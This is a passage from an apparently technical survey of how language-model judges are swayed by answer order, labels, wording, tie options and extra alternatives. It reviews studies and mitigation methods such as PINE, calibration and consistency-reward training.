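The 2023 papers mostly found that judges favoured the first answer. This is still the more common direction in *PRIMEAPE* and in LechMazur's benchmark, although GPT-5 leaned towards the second reply in *PRIMEAPE* and Mistral Large 3 tended to score the second story higher in LechMazur's benchmark. In *LLMAdBench*, most judges favoured the second version and Llama 4 Maverick was the exception. All three judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested also favoured the second reply.

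*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates a judge's preference for one answer's content (q) from its preference for whichever answer comes first (b). It scores each verdict from 2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). The verdict is q + b when the answer in question comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Adding the two verdicts and halving gives b, while subtracting the second from the first and halving gives q.

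Suppose the judge rates the first answer slightly better (1) and, after the swap, rates the first answer much better (2). Then b is 1.5 and q is −0.5, so the judge prefers the answer originally shown second on content, but its preference for the first slot is stronger. Over 500 pairs per judge, the average b was 0.89 for a Nemotron model and −0.33 for both a DeepSeek and a Qwen model. Nemotron's average q was only −0.07. The method assumes that the step from a tie to "slightly better" is as large as the step from "slightly better" to "much better", which may not be true.

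The same judge can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot twice about three times as often as the second. On summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second slot twice for 273 pairs and the first slot twice for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second slot even more heavily on those summaries, by 794 pairs to 1. In the table from Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro both favoured the second answer on MT-Bench and the first on DevBench, though GPT-4's preference on MT-Bench was tiny.

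The quality of the answers may also affect which position a model favours. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested several models on résumés and colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later options when they were worse. If so, a correction that always subtracts a fixed bonus for the first slot would improve the judgments of some pairs and worsen others.

### Whether flips on close pairs matter

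If two answers are equally good, neither verdict is a mistake. A judge that always picks the first answer will give each answer half the wins, as long as each comes first half the time. On this view, high flip rates on lightly edited stories are weak evidence of how well the judge would do on pairs in which one answer is better.

Denney and DiGiuseppe used JEV's verdicts to give each survey answer a score. About 9% of the verdicts flipped when the order of the two answers was reversed, but the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, so the order hardly changed the overall scale. Each answer's score draws on many comparisons, which probably helped the errors average out.

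A flip also doesn't show that one order is less accurate than the other. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that if exactly one answer is correct, a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy on such pairs is therefore 50%, whichever order the evaluator uses. That is no better than tossing a coin, which is a problem unless the answers are equally good.

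Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, asked judges to choose the sounder design from two nearly identical descriptions of an experiment. One description came from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was a copy with one serious flaw added, such as a comparison that gives one method more tuning than the other. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample checked by human reviewers.

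Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single judgments, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair it got right in only one order counts half as much toward the first figure as a pair it got right in both, so the 23-point gap means that it changed its choice on about 46% of pairs when the order was reversed. On MT-Bench, the same model's first-position share was within half a point of 50%. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were right in both orders for about 78% to 79% of pairs. All these results make judges look worse than they would on an ordinary sample, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models could solve in both orders.

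In most of these flips, the judge had found the planted flaw in the order it got right, rather than guessing luckily. When a model was right in only one order, Ebadian and colleagues had another model check whether its explanation had identified the flaw. For Opus 4.6, it had in 92% of cases. In one example, a judge called the flawed design's decision to exclude certain failures a "red flag" when the original design came first, but praised the same decision when the flawed design came first. The judges were usually right when the sound design came first, so many of these errors favored a flawed design in the first slot.

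Flips can also distort a measured preference when every pair appears in both orders. Suppose a text wins a share s of the pairs that order does not decide, and order decides a share f of all pairs. The text wins exactly one of the two judgments on each pair that order decides, so its overall win rate is

½ + (1 − f)(s − ½)

If s is 80%, the overall win rate is 68% when order decides 40% of pairs, and 56% when it decides 80%. Two judges with equally strong preferences can therefore appear to have stronger and weaker ones just because one is more sensitive to order.

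Order effects distorted some results in the data that Żatuchin reanalysed to see whether models favour their own writing. Llama 3.1 70B seemed biased against its own product descriptions, which scored 19.5 points below the average in the comparisons involving other models. But order had decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions, against 26% in the other comparisons. When the pairs that order decided were excluded, the difference was 1.9 points in favour of its own descriptions. Mixtral, another open model, seemed to favour its own descriptions by 12.1 points, but this fell to 0.2 points after the same correction. Across the four cases that Żatuchin could check, these errors nearly cancelled, with an average difference of −2.6 points before the correction and −2.5 after it. The correction therefore did not change the overall conclusion that models showed no clear preference for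 their own text, but anyone who had studied only Llama or only Mixtral without it would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Order can distort rankings most when one system's answers always come first. In the 2023 experiment with Vicuna and ChatGPT, order alone could decide which model won. Norman and colleagues' figures suggest how large the error could be with newer judges. If two equally good systems always appeared in the same order, a judge with Qwen 3 8B's order bias would give one of them about 69% of the wins. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias, the split would be about 50.2% to 49.8%.

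## Why model judges favour a position, and attempts to correct the judge

People may favour an option because they stop looking once they find an acceptable one. A language model processes every word of both answers, but its design makes it process the first differently from the second. Its training and the labels on the answers can also affect which answer it favours.

### How a transformer reads two answers

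Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates each token's list with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The model calculates the weights from the tokens, so the update to a pronoun, for example, can come mostly from the noun it refers to.

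Most of these models use *causal attention*, in which a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. When a judge reads two answers, only the second answer's tokens can draw on the other answer. If the second answer mentions a fact that the first leaves out, the model cannot update its representation of the first and can only take the omission into account later, for example when it writes the verdict.

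Causal attention can also give early text more influence. Suppose a prompt has three parts (first answer, second answer, verdict), and each part gives equal weight to itself and every earlier part. After one layer, each part supplies a third of the verdict's representation. But half of the second answer's representation comes from the first answer, so in the next layer the verdict draws on the first answer both directly and through the second. After two layers, the first answer's share is 61%, the second answer's is 28% and the verdict's is 11%. After three, the first answer's share is 79%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives this build-up mathematically for deep networks.

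*Position encoding*, which gives the model information about where tokens are, can favour later text. With RoPE, the most popular method, attention tends to weaken with distance, so the verdict draws more on the second answer, which is closer to it. According to the 2025 theory, this only partly offsets the advantage of early text.

Transformers also have *residual connections*, which add each layer's result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. If each part in the example keeps half of its old representation at every layer, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle has the least influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, 2026) combine all three mechanisms and often get this U-shape. They compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of models and datasets.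 Its average error was about 85% smaller than that of two simpler methods.

These theories predict how much each part of a prompt influences the output, but not which answer the judge will prefer. More influence could hurt a bad answer by making its faults more prominent. Some of the mechanisms also give more influence to the first answer and others to the second, so together they are consistent with a bias towards either position.

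Two models from the same family can also differ in position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), judges chose the best of three or four images. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the first image 48.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected without position bias. The 8-billion-parameter version chose it 27.3% of the time, although changing the order of the images still changed its choice for 43% of prompts. The larger model's choices also agreed better with human ratings.

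The layout of the prompt also affects which position a judge favours. The four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* saw the original article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot twice for 52% of pairs and the second slot twice for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Perhaps a judge can more easily check a summary against an article beside it, but this explanation is untested because the experiment did not measure attention.

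### PINE: making the order irrelevant

Causal attention and position encoding are the only parts of a transformer that treat a token differently because of its position. If attention and position encoding treat two answers symmetrically, the order of the answers cannot affect the output. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PINE, a method that achieves this symmetry without retraining the model.

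PINE first lets the tokens in each answer attend to every token in the other answer. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, because the model needs information about word order.

PINE then replaces the answers' positions in the prompt with new ones. When a token in one answer attends to the other answer, PINE treats the token's own answer as the later of the two. For the tokens after both answers, including the verdict, it calculates how much attention each answer would get without position encoding. It averages this attention over the answer's length, so that longer answers don't have an automatic advantage. It then treats the answer with the higher average as the closer one. PINE repeats these steps in every layer.

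Wang and colleagues prove that PINE gives the same output in either order. This guarantees consistency but not accuracy, so they also tested it on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Compared with ordinary judging in a random order, PINE raised accuracy for eight of nine models, by 0.6 to 5.1 points, and lowered it by 1.0 point for Qwen1.5-72B. On the reasoning questions, all nine improved, by 0.8 to 11.7 points.

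The gains on reasoning questions may be overstated. Accuracy in a random order should be close to the average of two figures: the accuracy when the better answer always comes first, and the accuracy when it always comes second. For several models, the reported figure is lower than both:

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
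| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

Measured against the average, Llama-3-70B's gain from PINE shrinks from 8.7 points to 3.5, and Llama-3-8B's gain shrinks from 8.1 points to almost nothing. Qwen1.5-72B scores 6.9 points lower with PINE. On the full benchmark, the gain is under 2 points for all but one model.

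PINE still did better than the alternatives that Wang and colleagues tried. One alternative makes order irrelevant by giving both answers the same positions and having the model process each without reference to the other. With this method, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the reasoning questions was only 56.5%, which suggests that a judge needs to take each answer into account when reading the other. Judging the answers in both orders and combining the results gave 69.0%, compared with 73.4% for PINE. PINE takes about twice as long as ordinary judging, and it requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outside evaluators cannot use it on closed models.

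### The slot and the label

Even if order has no effect, a judge may prefer the label "A" to "B", or "1" to "2". In an ordinary swap test, an answer that moves from the first slot to the second usually also changes its label from A to B, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, use all four possible arrangements of two answers, X and Y:

| Arrangement | First slot | Second slot |
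|---|---|---|
| Original | X, labelled A | Y, labelled B |
| Answers move with their labels | Y, labelled B | X, labelled A |
| Answers move and labels stay (the usual swap) | Y, labelled A | X, labelled B |
| Only the labels move | X, labelled B | Y, labelled A |

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge chooses the one in the first slot 70% of the time when it is labelled A but 45% when it is labelled B. In log-odds, where a 50% chance is zero, these figures are 0.85 and −0.20. If the effects of slot and label add up, the slot effect is half the sum (0.32) and the label effect is half the difference (0.52). With the slot effect alone, the judge would choose the first answer 58% of the time, and with the label effect alone, it would choose the answer labelled A 63% of the time.

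Experiments differ on whether an option's label or its position biases a model more. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that labels mattered more for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the labels, so that B could be in any position, barely changed the bias, while removing the labels reduced it a lot. But for two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the bias on some tests, perhaps because the label and position effects had partly cancelled each other out.

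Labels also outweighed position in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), which reversed the numbers on three images without moving the images. When two judges compared the images in pairs, the share of winners in the last slot fell from 83% to 2% for one judge and from 80% to 1% for the other, because the judges were following the number 3 rather than the slot. The share fell less when the judges chose from the whole list, from 45% to 19% and from 46% to 24%.

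Other experiments suggest that the preference comes from an option's position. When *When the Judge Acts* replaced the letters with arbitrary two-character codes, the smaller Qwen model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing among many numbered options still favoured those listed early when the numbering was reversed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also found that position had a larger effect than the label on legal multiple-choice questions.

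Changing the labels does not reliably correct the bias. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tried rare symbols with no natural order, and the bias changed unpredictably. The choice of labels can still make a large difference. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B judged difficult pairs from JudgeBench. Its flip rate was 51% with the labels X and Y, 70% with A and B, and 78% with 1 and 2.

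Li and colleagues corrected for both effects by adjusting the judge's probabilities until its judgements agreed as closely as possible across the different arrangements, without using any correct answers. They measured consistency with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. For ChatGPT on RewardBench, correcting for either labels or slots alone raised kappa from 20 to 27, and correcting for both raised it to 32. Accuracy rose too, from 65.3% to 67.1%. Across three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points for ChatGPT and two smaller models.

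### What training contributes

A judge could learn a position bias from unbalanced training examples. If the better answer comes first in 60% of its training pairs, a judge that cannot decide will be right more often if it picks the first. The most accurate adjustment is to multiply the odds that the first answer is better by 1.5. This raises a 50% chance to 60% but a 90% chance only to 93%, so the bias would mostly change verdicts on close pairs.

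Order also affects choices between outputs that people rate further apart. In *When the Judge Acts*, the smaller Qwen model's choice changed with the order for 63% of prompts in the third with the smallest differences in human ratings, and for 54% in the third with the largest.

Developers can balance the examples by training on both orders. *JudgeLM* (2023) did this by adding copies of its training pairs with the answers swapped. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tested whether a reward for consistency works better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about 22,000 pairs and then give a verdict, rewarding one version for each correct verdict and another only when it was right in both orders.

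The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark whose questions have checkable answers. The last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy in each order and the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 39.3% | 22.4% |
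| Trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

Training on each pair in one random order made the judge more accurate and more consistent. Adding the second order hardly helped, perhaps because random orders were already balanced on average. Compared with training on both orders, the consistency reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate. It raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders by 4.8 points and the share it got wrong in both by 5.8 points.

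The reward looks somewhat better on JudgeBench, where the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, and the share it got right in neither order rose from 27.5% to 28.5%. That test had only 350 pairs.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score each answer separately, which rules out any effect of order within a pair. It scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of the PPE pairs and gave equal scores in 9.4%. The researchers conclude that this judge is better than the pairwise judges, because it was right more often than those judges were right in both orders. But if each tie counts as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, about the same as that of the pairwise judges.

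Later projects have developed the idea of a consistency reward. *MJ1* (2026) applies it to a judge of images and text. For each training example, the judge writes 32 evaluations, and each has a counterpart with the answers swapped. Training skips any example on which all 32 original evaluations are wrong, so the judge cannot be rewarded there just for using the right format. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a judge generate its own training labels and uses consistency to improve them. This raised a consistency score by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

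*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's preferences can differ from people's even after position effects are gone. For example, a reward for consistency alone would not correct a preference for longer answers. J1's reward avoids this problem during training because it requires both verdicts to be correct as well as consistent, but its results on PPE show that the judge can still become consistently wrong on new questions.

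### Reasoning before the verdict

Many evaluators ask a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, hoping it will pay more attention to the content. Villuri and colleagues found that this can make verdicts much more stable. They told judges to answer with a single character, but three small Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. Evaluators can still force a verdict in these cases by taking whichever of the two labels has the higher probability of coming next. On 924 such pairs, the forced verdict flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers were swapped, almost always because the model chose the first slot in both orders. When the model could write before deciding, the verdict flipped 47.5% of the time.

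Writing first made the models' choices less dependent on position, but accuracy hardly changed. It differed by less than a point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, and the models were close to guessing on these pairs with either method.

Reasoning can also make the bias worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured the difference between a judge's two judgments of the same pair of answers, one in each order. Removing the step-by-step reasoning always lowered the average squared difference, even when it raised the average absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so reasoning seems to produce more extreme reversals, possibly because a judge that has written an argument for one answer then puts nearly all its probability on one verdict.

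Analysing each answer separately before comparing them can reduce a judge's position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, judges wrote notes on each summary, then used the same notes to compare the summaries on four criteria in both orders. When judges had to pick a winner, the notes lowered the flip rate in five of eight settings and raised it in three. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, the rate fell from 82% to 63%, but for GPT-OSS-120b with the article first, it rose from 33% to 41%. When judges could also call a tie, the notes lowered the flip rate in all eight settings. The experiment had no human verdicts, so it cannot show whether the notes made judges more accurate.

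Even judges trained to reason can depend heavily on order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several of them with the answers in their original order, in reverse and in random order. RRM-7B's score on a test of following instructions changed by 46.2 points. The scores of two versions of RM-R1-7B changed by about 10 and 12 points on a different test. The paper's own judge, which saw answers in random order during training, remained stable.

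### Telling the judge to ignore order

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge that order should not affect its decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends this, but the evidence is poor. Li and colleagues tested it with six judges on three benchmarks. The table shows their average consistency, measured with kappa:

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
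| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| ChatGPT | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 77.6 |

Consistency fell for five of the six judges, although the two strongest changed little. The instruction also told judges to ignore length and labels, so the warning about order may not have caused the whole drop.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested similar advice on a different order effect. Its judges scored one text at a time, using prompts that listed the possible scores in different orders. Telling the judge to ignore that order reduced the bias by only 1%, and step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%. The most effective prompt included two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, and reduced the bias by 34%. These reductions don't show whether the judge's scores became more accurate.

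## How the wording and the options offered change a comparison

The question's wording, the answers it allows, and what else the judge evaluates at the same time can also change which output wins. The best-known example, from survey research, involves two words that look like opposites.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

In an experiment that Rugg published in 1941, interviewers asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to CBS News, 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, even though not allowing something means forbidding it. If the two groups held similar views, at least 21% of people would have answered no to both questions.

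Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* gives Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Many later researchers also blamed the word's extreme connotations. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) describes the general pattern as a tendency to answer "no" to questions that use "forbid".

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the wording changes the attitude people call to mind or how they turn that attitude into a "yes" or "no". Experiments support the second explanation. Someone mildly opposed to the speeches can answer "no" to "allow" and also "no" to "forbid", because forbidding them seems too strong. Both questions then measure the same attitude equally well, but people switch between "yes" and "no" at a different strength of opinion for each.

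This explanation does not directly apply to a forced choice between two outputs, because the rater must pick one as better and has no threshold to shift. It could matter when ties are allowed, since a rater who finds "worse" too harsh for a slightly weaker reply may call a tie instead.

Asking "Which is better?" and asking "Which is worse?" could produce different winners. A rater looking for the better reply may concentrate on strengths, and one looking for the worse reply may concentrate on faults, so a reply with a brilliant explanation and one serious error could be chosen as both the better and the worse one. Position bias would also favor a different reply under each question. If a judge cannot tell which of two replies is better and names the first one 60% of the time under either question, the first reply wins 60% of comparisons under "better" but only 40% under "worse".

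### Words that pull a model towards an answer

To test the effect of comparative words, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 arithmetic problems about two people's time, money or activities. The models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Some prompts were neutral, while others included "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question or in a remark, such as that one person often spends more.

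The models tended to err toward the word in the prompt. When "equal" was the wrong answer, they rarely gave it with a neutral prompt, but they gave it in up to 94% of those problems when the prompt contained "equal". The larger models were less affected, and reasoning before answering helped, especially when the model could write freely instead of filling in a fixed format.

The models made many errors even with the neutral prompt, which has no such word. The smallest Qwen model answered "more" in 93% of the problems where that was wrong, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 26%. The problems also have one correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence about judgments of quality. If the effect carries over to those judgments, asking "Is reply A better than reply B?" would favour A more than asking "Which reply is better?" does.

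Researchers who test opposite wordings need to report accuracy for each wording separately. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models which of two cities is larger and which is smaller, with several wordings and both orders, and measures accuracy over all the prompts together. If half of the prompts ask for the smaller city, a model that always names the larger one scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses.

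Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested how the wording of a question affects a pairwise comparison. They had a model choose between descriptions of two clothing businesses, using five questions with the same meaning and asking each one 20 times. The original question told the model to take an investor's view and say which business was "more likely to succeed". Changing "likely" to "probable" made no significant difference. Asking which business "has the greater likelihood of success" changed the model's average probability of choosing a given business by 16.5 percentage points. Moving the words about the investor to the end of the question gave results that differed from those of the other four versions by 8 to 28 points.

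The answer format also affected GPT-4o-mini's judgments. When it had to answer yes or no to the statement that business A was better than business B, it almost always answered "no". When it rated its agreement on a five-point scale or gave a probability, its answers leaned towards "yes".

Camuffo and colleagues also changed the question's meaning. Asking which business was "better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" shifted the result by about 13 points, and asking for an environmental activist's view instead of an investor's shifted it by 69. All these results come from a single pair of businesses, so they show that wording can matter a great deal but not how often it does. The shifts in this case need not be errors, since a good idea can be badly written and an activist has reasons to disagree with an investor. An evaluator who asks only which output is "better" leaves the judge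 to decide what that means.

### Offering a tie

Close pairs produce many flips, and letting the judge call a tie might reduce them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested this by adding the answer "Equal" to the prompt in a second run, using the same four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries that had produced flip rates of 24% to 53% under forced choice.

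A forced choice has two possible outcomes when the order is swapped: the same summary wins twice, or the winner reverses. Offering "Equal" adds two more. A judge may call a tie in both orders, which is a consistent verdict, or in only one order, which is not. The table shows how often each outcome occurred, with the article either before or after the summaries:

| Judge | Article | Reversal, forced choice | Reversal, "Equal" offered | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders | Same winner in both orders |
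|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | First | 28.0% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 5.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Last | 45.9% | 42.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | First | 27.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% | 12.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Last | 48.6% | 32.3% | 24.8% | 4.9% | 37.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | First | 25.2% | 14.3% | 24.2% | 8.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Last | 23.7% | 18.1% | 13.3% | 2.8% | 65.8% |
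| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 53.2% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Last | 32.7% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% | 69.2% |

With a tie option, reversals fell in seven of the eight settings. But if a tie in only one order also counts as inconsistent, the judges became less consistent in six of the eight. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, while its total inconsistency rose to 39.2%.

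The "Equal" option mostly hid order dependence instead of removing it. In seven of the eight settings, the reversal rate among pairs that still had a winner in both orders was within about 6 points of the rate for all pairs under forced choice. For GPT-5-mini with the article last, the rates were 46% and 49%. If judges had used "Equal" mainly for pairs they would otherwise have decided by position, reversals should have become rare among the pairs that still had a winner.

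DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first was the exception. It called a tie for only one pair in 1,200, but its reversals rose by almost 17 points because it chose the first summary 84.5% of the time instead of 75.6%. Offering an option can therefore change a judge's verdicts even if the judge almost never uses it.

Random variation explains little of this for two of the judges. The study placed the article last and looked at cases where a judge named a winner both with and without the option. Adding the option changed the winner in 24% of these cases for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Repeating an identical prompt changed the winner in only about 2% and 4%. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, repeating the prompt changed the winner in 11% to 15% of cases, nearly as often as adding the option did.

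Ties in both orders seem to carry some information. On average, the summaries in those pairs were closer in meaning than the summaries in pairs with a winner in both orders. The difference was modest, and nobody checked whether people would also call the tied summaries equal.

The tie option worked best in combination with the written notes described in the previous section. With both, and a separate verdict on each of four criteria, total inconsistency was between 11% and 36%, lower than under the plain forced choice in seven of the eight settings. However, the judges picked the same summary in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%, despite an instruction in the prompt to use ties sparingly. A judge that calls every pair a tie is perfectly consistent but useless for ranking, so a flip rate means little without the share of pairs that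 had a consistent winner.

Inconsistency remained high when the judges had to compare content. The median inconsistency was 43% for informativeness, which depends on which facts a summary includes, and 4% for fluency, where most verdicts were ties.

### The order of scores and criteria

Order can matter even when the judge sees only one text, because the possible scores are themselves a list of options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six judges with a rubric that described what each score from 1 to 5 meant. The descriptions appeared in ten different orders, which together put every score in every place twice. A judge unaffected by order would therefore choose the description in each place exactly 20% of the time. The table shows the results for news summaries:

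| Judge | Chose the first description | Chose the last description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

As with pairs of answers, the direction of the bias depended on the judge. Rubrics with two or nine scores generally produced more bias than rubrics with three or five. When the judges scored several answers to the same prompt, the order of the descriptions changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

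Averaging a judge's scores over the ten orders brought them closer to human ratings mainly when the judge had a strong bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging raised the correlation with human ratings of summaries by 0.083 compared with ten runs in the usual order. Qwen3.5-9B showed no clear improvement on short stories.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that when one prompt asked about several criteria, their order also significantly changed the scores. Camuffo and colleagues measured the size of this effect for a single business plan. Four models scored the plan from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, 30 times in each of two orders. The order made a significant difference in 29 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion, when chance alone would produce about two. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the team differed by about 12 points between the two orders. GPT-5's scores differed by no more than 4.5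 points on any criterion.

### Judging together or separately

Camuffo and colleagues also compared scoring all ten criteria in one prompt with scoring each in a separate prompt. The scores differed significantly in 31 of the 40 combinations. The largest difference was 15 points, in GPT-4o's scores for how well the plan was structured, and GPT-5's largest was almost 10. The experiment shows that questions about one text can affect each other, but not which scores were more accurate or what happens when a judge sees two texts together.

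The usual argument favours comparing two texts over rating each one alone. *QuRating* (2024) reported that language models judge more reliably when they compare texts, and that they can detect finer differences in quality. It tested this by asking GPT-3.5 to rate or compare ten documents that the researchers had already ranked by writing style.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) that comparisons also magnify differences that should not affect the result. In pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when four open models scored each answer separately.

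In a second test, judges were supposed to assess only whether answers followed the prompt's formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. Judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of these pairs when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, although the prompt offered that option. If two answers are equally good on the criterion, style may be the only difference judges can notice.

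Separate scores could be harder to sway simply because they are coarse. On a seven-point scale, many pairs of answers tie, including some in which one answer is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 3,662 of 7,000 pairs had equal separate scores even though a reference measure of quality rated one answer higher. When the judge compared the answers in those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate.

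The two studies disagree mainly because they used different pairs. In the 2026 study, most of the extra differences that comparison revealed were real, whereas Tripathi and colleagues deliberately created irrelevant ones. But coarse scores do not explain all of their results. Judges comparing a pair often preferred an assertive answer that broke one or two of three instructions, while separate scores still identified the better answer about as well as before.

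A win in a direct comparison also shows little about how much better the winner is. Yagubyan had two judges score answers separately on a ten-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of answers. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, but their picks often changed from run to run.

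Separate scores always produce a ranking, but pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tripathi and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B chose A over B and B over C, it failed to choose A over C in 10.8% of cases. The 70-billion-parameter version failed in 7.6%. Order effects may cause many of these failures. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that at most 1.7% of triples formed a cycle when all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. Fewer than half of the triples met that condition.

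### Adding a third output

When a judge chooses among more than two outputs, the extra ones can affect how the first two compare. The Bradley–Terry model extends to larger sets by making each output's chance of winning proportional to e^r, where r is its score. The odds of A against B are then e^(r_A − r_B) whatever else is in the set, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

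Adding a third option often changes how people choose between the original two. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a classic 1982 design by Huber and colleagues that adds a *decoy*, an option that is worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose reply A is more accurate and reply B is clearer. A decoy could be a third reply that is less accurate and slightly less clear than B, but still clearer than A. There is no reason to choose this reply over B, but a decoy effect occurs if its presence makes B look better and shifts choices from A to B.

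In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the effect when choosing between two job candidates with different strengths. Adding a third candidate who was inferior to one of the two made the models more likely to choose that one of the original pair. When the qualifications were numbers, the effect was strongest if the third candidate was worse on all of them. These are older models, and an inferior option is much easier to spot in short lists of qualifications than in two long replies.

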